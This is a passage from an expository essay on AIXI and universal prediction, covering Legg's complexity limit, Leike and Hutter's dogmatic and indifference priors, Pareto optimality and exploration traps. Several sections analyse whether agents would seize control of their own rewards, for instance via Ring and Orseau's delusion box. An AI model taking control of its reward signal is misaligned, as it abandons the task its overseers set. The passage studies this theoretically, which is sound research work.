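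Neither agent's definition specifies how to obtain a sufficiently good predictor. Grau-Moya and colleagues tried to train one in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024). They used universal Turing machines to generate a wide range of sequences and trained neural networks to predict them. They wanted the networks to predict as Solomonoff's method would, with most of the computing done in advance. The results suggest that networks can learn general prediction strategies from such data, though a network of fixed size cannot match Solomonoff's method on every computable sequence.

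Genewein and colleagues apply these results to current AI. Training a large language model to predict internet text can be seen as a limited approximation of universal prediction, and the results on Self-AIXI and AIQI suggest that a good enough predictor needs little else to become a general agent. Genewein and colleagues think this gives some theoretical support to the idea that present methods could achieve a great deal, but call the arguments "neither complete nor conclusive". They also say that algorithms that are both practical and scalable remain elusive, and that the theory has not been the main driver of modern AI. The success of language models is weak evidence for AIXI as a design, because developers built them mostly without the theory and researchers used it to interpret them afterwards.

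### Why a universal predictor cannot be simple

Legg proves in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) that no algorithm as compact as AIXI's one-line definition can do nearly as well at prediction. His proof uses the same trick as the proof that no program can compute AIXI. For any computable predictor, he constructs a program, only slightly longer than the predictor, that always outputs the opposite of the predicted bit, so the predictor gets every bit wrong.

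A computable predictor that can learn every sequence generated by a program of up to $n$ bits must itself contain roughly $n$ bits or more, even with unlimited time and data. Solomonoff's method is exempt from this limit only because it is incomputable.

A neural network's complexity in this sense is the length of the shortest program that could reproduce its predictions, however many parameters it has. A network with a billion parameters is still simple if a short training script could regenerate it from scratch. One trained on a large amount of human text may be far more complex, because the script would also have to include the text.

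Legg's theorem concerns predictors that can learn every sequence up to some level of complexity. Simple predictors can still learn some very complex sequences. One that always predicts 0 will learn any sequence that is all zeros after some point, however complex its beginning. A fairly simple program might therefore do very well in our world, but it could not have anything like AIXI's generality.

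### Whether predictions about AIXI carry over

Muehlhauser and Hibbard base their predictions about future machines on variants of AIXI rather than on AIXI itself. These variants assume that the environment contains a finite amount of information, so a computer could run them. Muehlhauser and Hibbard say that the results about agents seizing control of their rewards do not depend on infinite computation.

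But a proof about one finite agent covers only that agent, so extending the result to another takes a new proof. Legg argues that Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits what mathematics can establish about powerful predictors beyond a moderate level of complexity, so such proofs may be impossible for the most capable systems.

Still, some of the arguments need much less than a full match with AIXI. Suppose an agent in Ring and Orseau's delusion box example is 90 per cent confident that the box exists and that honest work yields an average reward of 0.5. Using the box is then worth at least 0.9, and honest work at most $0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.55$. The gap is at least 0.35, so an agent that always takes the action it rates highest would still choose the box if each estimate were off by up to 0.17. The agent needs only reasonably accurate estimates of those two options, which require far less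 than unlimited computing power.

A finite agent can fail to meet even that condition. The Pac-Man agent used 26 bits to record each cycle and looked back 96 bits, so its predictions drew on less than four cycles of recent history. It also planned only four cycles ahead, so its search could not have found a five-step plan to take control of its reward if nothing was gained before the last step. AIXItl would seize its reward only if some program could prove a high enough rating for doing so within the limits on time and length. Muehlhauser and Hibbard are right that the reward-control argument does not need infinite computation, but whether it applies to a particular machine depends on what that machine can represent, how far ahead it plans and how accurately it estimates the results.

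## The defence of AIXI as an ideal, and the problem of its prior

AIXI's defenders can accept that no computer will ever run it and argue that this does not matter. A theory can define the best possible behaviour without explaining how to achieve it, and a clear definition of the ideal may help people reason about agents that fall short of it.

### The comparison with chess

In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued, correctly, that a person was hidden inside a famous chess-playing automaton. But he also thought that no machine could ever play chess, because chess moves do not necessarily follow from one another as the steps of a calculation do. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching every legal continuation to the end of the game. No computer could finish that search, so Shannon also described an imperfect player that looks a few moves ahead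 and counts the pieces. It took another 47 years and several new ideas before IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

Shannon's exhaustive search established what a chess program has to approximate, though it did not show anyone how to build Deep Blue. Someone who cannot describe a solution even with unlimited computing power has probably not understood the problem. On this view, AIXI established what a general agent has to approximate, and real agents approach it as their computing power grows.

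Proponents of this defence concede that an idealisation can remove the difficulty under study. For example, an AI that is to safely design a successor as capable as itself must be able to trust a successor whose decisions it cannot predict. An ideal agent that simulates each candidate exactly avoids this problem, but only because it is larger than anything it designs. AIXI likewise gives no guidance on how a limited mind should choose which hypotheses to consider, which was Wang's complaint.

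The comparison with chess also makes AIXI seem more computable and better defined than it is. A chess game is drawn after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, so every game ends and a large enough computer could finish the search. No computer, however large, could finish the calculation for AIXI. The best a computer can do is make guesses that converge on a nearly optimal policy. Chess has a single set of rules, so two programmers who search the whole tree will agree on the value of every position. Even if two people could calculate AIXI's choice exactly, they might disagree, because they might measure program length on different universal Turing machines.

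### Why the choice of machine matters more to an agent

The choice of universal machine matters little to a predictor in the long run. Any universal machine can run programs written for another if it first reads a translator, so switching machines lengthens the shortest program for a sequence by at most the length of the translator. The number of mistakes Solomonoff's method makes on a sequence is at most a fixed multiple of the length of that program. Switching machines therefore raises this limit by at most a fixed amount, however long the sequence continues.

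That fixed amount can be large. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) calculates that a switch that changes program lengths by at most $c$ bits can multiply an environment's starting weight by up to $4^c$, which is about a million when $c = 10$.

A predictor recovers from a bad prior because it observes the right answer after every guess. An agent observes only the results of the actions it takes, so AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own policy but may never learn what other actions would have earned. A false belief about an action can therefore stop AIXI from ever taking the action that would refute it.

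### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how far this can go. They take any computable policy, such as "do nothing", and make AIXI follow it by changing only the prior:

1. Start with an ordinary universal prior.
2. Define a trap environment. While the agent follows the chosen policy, the trap returns observations and rewards with exactly the probabilities that the ordinary prior gives them. Once the agent departs from the policy, the trap pays 0 forever.
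3. Form a new prior that gives weight $1/2$ to the trap and divides a further weight of $\varepsilon/2$ among all environments in their old proportions. Every environment keeps some weight, so the new prior is still universal.

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the trap has a weight of 0.5 and the ordinary mixture 0.05, which normalize to $1/1.1 \approx 0.909$ and $0.1/1.1 \approx 0.091$. As long as AIXI follows the policy, the two make the same predictions, so no observation can shift weight between them.

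If AIXI departs from the policy, the trap gives a reward of 0 from then on and the ordinary mixture can give at most 1, so the expected reward is at most $0.909 \times 0 + 0.091 \times 1 = 0.091$. If it keeps to the policy, its expected reward is whatever the policy would earn under the ordinary prior. AIXI obeys as long as that exceeds 0.1.

For example, in a game that pays 1 for each correctly predicted bit, a policy that gets only every third bit right earns 1/3 on average. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior for this policy would keep following it, although tossing a coin would earn 1/2 on average. With a row of slot machines, it could keep playing one that pays poorly and never try the next.

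The same change of prior would hardly affect a predictor, because every environment keeps at least a twentieth of its old weight. Suppose a predictor's penalty is one bit when it gave the actual outcome a probability of 1/2, two bits for 1/4, and so on. The new prior would then add at most $\log_2 20$, or about 4.3 bits, to its total penalty over an endless sequence.

Leike and Hutter also construct an "indifference prior" for an AIXI with a fixed lifetime. For an agent with two buttons, the prior uses a new universal machine that reads, at the start of each program, one extra bit for every cycle of the agent's life. A 1 swaps the buttons in that cycle. Every pattern of swaps has the same weight, and AIXI cannot predict later swaps from those it has already seen. All policies therefore have the same expected reward, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

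Limiting AIXI's computation does not solve the problem. AIXItl admits only programs that come with a proof that they never overestimate their own expected reward, and Leike constructs a universal machine for which it admits none. This machine searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic while it runs. If it found one, it would output an estimate of 2, when the highest possible reward is 1. If the axioms are consistent, this never happens and the machine behaves like an ordinary one. But Gödel showed that nobody can then prove the consistency of these axioms from the axioms themselves. There is therefore no proof that rules out the false estimate, and AIXItl rejects every program, whatever its limits on time and length.

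### What remains of AIXI's optimality

AIXI has the highest Legg-Hutter intelligence only if the score and the agent use the same universal machine. Leike and Hutter show that when the two machines differ, an AIXI with a dogmatic prior for a bad policy can score arbitrarily close to the lowest possible value on an ordinary version of the measure.

Changing the measure has the same effect. Suppose an environment gives a reward of 0 forever if the agent's first action is the one an ordinary AIXI would take, and 1 forever otherwise. If the measure gives this environment a weight of 0.999, that AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. A similar construction can bring any computable policy, including doing nothing, within any chosen margin of the top score.

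Hutter had also proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal over the class of all computable environments. If policy B does better than policy A in some environment, the two must first act differently in some situation. A computable environment can lead up to that situation, then give a reward of 1 forever to an agent that acts as A does and 0 forever to one that acts as B does. B therefore does worse than A in that environment.

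In 2005 Hutter wrote that he expected AIXI to be "universally optimal". Leike disputes this in his thesis, concluding that AIXI has no optimality property left that is both non-trivial and independent of the prior.

These results are independent of the incomputability objection and do not answer it. In the proofs, AIXI calculates everything exactly, yet it still does nothing under some priors. Even with unlimited computing power, someone would have to choose a universal machine to determine AIXI's behaviour, and AIXI's definition does not specify which one.

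One result in the same paper favours AIXI on the question of incomputability. If distant rewards count for less and less, then for any chosen margin, some computable policy scores within that margin of AIXI. The policy uses a table that stores AIXI's action for every possible history up to some point. But the table would be enormous, and the proof provides no way of filling it in.

### Consequences for the ceiling and for predictions

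Each universal machine gives its own measure of average score, with its own maximum. No policy scores higher than the AIXI defined with that machine, but a policy near the top by one measure may be near the bottom by another. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of machine may matter in practice, although theorists often treat it as irrelevant. They suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training a predictor on it, which in effect builds knowledge of our world into the prior.

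Their claim that AIXI's theory limits how efficiently any system can learn from data is better supported than claims about how well it can act. The data limit concerns prediction, where changing the machine adds at most a bounded amount of total error, and there is no such bound for action.

Predictions of behaviour also need a premise about the prior. Ring and Orseau's argument about the delusion box assumed that the agent had explored enough to take the box seriously. Suppose AIXI instead has a dogmatic prior with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ for a policy of honest work, and expects this work to yield 0.5 on average. It then values using the box at no more than 0.091, so it leaves the box alone. A different dogmatic prior could make it pursue the box from the start. Whether AIXI would seize control of its reward therefore depends on the universal machine, unless the argument also specifies what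 the agent has come to believe.

Bennett (2024) goes further in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, arguing that AIXI-based claims about superintelligence are subjective. How well a program performs depends on the interpreter that connects it to the world, so a claim about the program alone is incomplete. Bennett compares the separation of software from hardware to Descartes's separation of mind from body, and proposes a theory in which the agent is part of its environment. Among policies that fit the known examples, Bennett favours the one that rules out the fewest other possibilities, rather than the simplest. Bennett uses this theory to derive an upper limit on intelligence that is meant to be objective, and concludes that artificial general intelligence will be safer and more limited than theorists have supposed.

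The first part of this argument follows from Leike and Hutter's results, at least for claims about performance. The alternative is less convincing because Bennett's upper limit assumes that all tasks are equally likely, which is itself a choice of prior. The dependence on an interpreter also doesn't make advanced AI any safer, because if one change of prior can make AIXI harmless, another can make it dangerous.

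### The search for a natural machine

Leike and Hutter call the machines in their proofs unnatural, and nobody would choose one by accident. In an ordinary programming language, a trap would need extra code beyond the code for the environment it imitates. If that extra code took 20 bits, the trap would have about a millionth of the weight of that environment. This suggests that an AIXI defined in such a language would be much less timid, but the argument is rough because AIXI also averages over infinitely many other programs.

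It is hard to say what makes a machine natural. One proposal is to accept only machines for which short translators can convert programs to and from those of a fixed reference machine. But the dogmatic machine for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ needs at most 4 extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. Translation in the other direction takes little more than descriptions of the ordinary machine and the chosen policy. If the policy is as simple as "do nothing", the dogmatic machine may well count as natural. The proposal also requires someone to choose the reference machine.

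In 2010 Markus Müller tried to avoid that choice by considering how easily universal machines simulate one another. He imagined each machine switching at random to simulating others, with shorter simulation programs more likely, and looked for the machines that would come up most often in the long run. Leike and Hutter call the attempt "remarkable but unsuccessful", because the process never settles into stable frequencies.

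Averaging over all universal machines does not help either, since someone still has to choose the weights. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that such averages produce the same class of priors as the individual machines. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests that people agree on a "Schelling point", a machine that everyone picks because they expect others to pick it. That would make results about prediction easier to compare, but it would not guarantee that an agent using the machine explores enough.

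### Whether AIXI should explore more

Despite their results, Leike and Hutter allow that AIXI "may still serve as a gold standard for AI", as long as people treat it as relative to a universal machine. AIXI's caution is also defensible. Every prior contains some knowledge, because how simple something is depends on the language used to describe it, and an agent that thinks an action will probably ruin it forever is right to avoid that action. AIXI also learns correctly about whatever it experiences, so its teachers could fix some false beliefs by making it take actions it would have avoided.

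This is a good defence of AIXI's rationality, since even the dogmatic AIXI makes the best choice given its beliefs. It is less useful for predicting what a superintelligence would do, because the prediction now depends on the knowledge that its designers built in. Teaching AIXI also has limits, because a trap that becomes active only after the lessons end would be consistent with everything AIXI saw during them.

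AIXI explores too little to guarantee good results even without a contrived prior. Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that, under every universal prior, there are computable environments in which AIXI never learns to act optimally. In Leike's version of the proof, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5, while exploring means following a long path that gives no reward. After enough unrewarded attempts, AIXI stops exploring, so it never discovers the reward of 1 that the path may later lead to.

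Leike shows that an agent using Thompson sampling does better in this respect. It acts on hypotheses drawn at random, so it keeps trying policies that AIXI would reject. Under the dogmatic prior with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, one draw in eleven would initially come from the ordinary mixture. Eventually such a draw makes the agent depart from the policy, and any reward it then receives refutes the prediction of a trap. Leike proves that if the prior gives some weight to every environment the agent considers, then in each of them the expected gap between the agent's future reward and the best still achievable shrinks to zero.

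But exploring can lose a lot of reward. Suppose one of 101 slot machines is known to pay 0.99 every time. One of the others pays 1 and the rest pay nothing, but the agent does not know which is which. Over 100 plays, an agent that stays with the known machine earns 1 less than if it had known the best machine from the start. Thompson sampling tries about 50 machines on average before it finds the best one, so it earns about 50 less. An agent that cares mainly about the near future is therefore right to stay with the known machine.

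Exploration can also be fatal. An agent that eventually learns to act optimally in every computable environment has to investigate every possible trap, in case it hides something valuable. Leike gives a formulation suggested by the philosopher Toby Ord: "Either the agent gets caught in a trap or it is not asymptotically optimal." A trapped agent still meets the guarantee of asymptotic optimality, as AIQI would. The guarantee also applies only in the long run, so an agent can waste any finite amount of time and still meet it.

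No strategy avoids this in general. Suppose one of two doors leads to a reward of 1 forever and the other to 0 forever, with no clue which is which. Any agent that must choose a door can lose all future reward on its first move. Leike proves a stronger guarantee, but only for environments in which an agent can recover from its mistakes. There, under some conditions on how the agent values future rewards, Thompson sampling's average loss per cycle shrinks to zero compared with an agent that knew the environment from the start.
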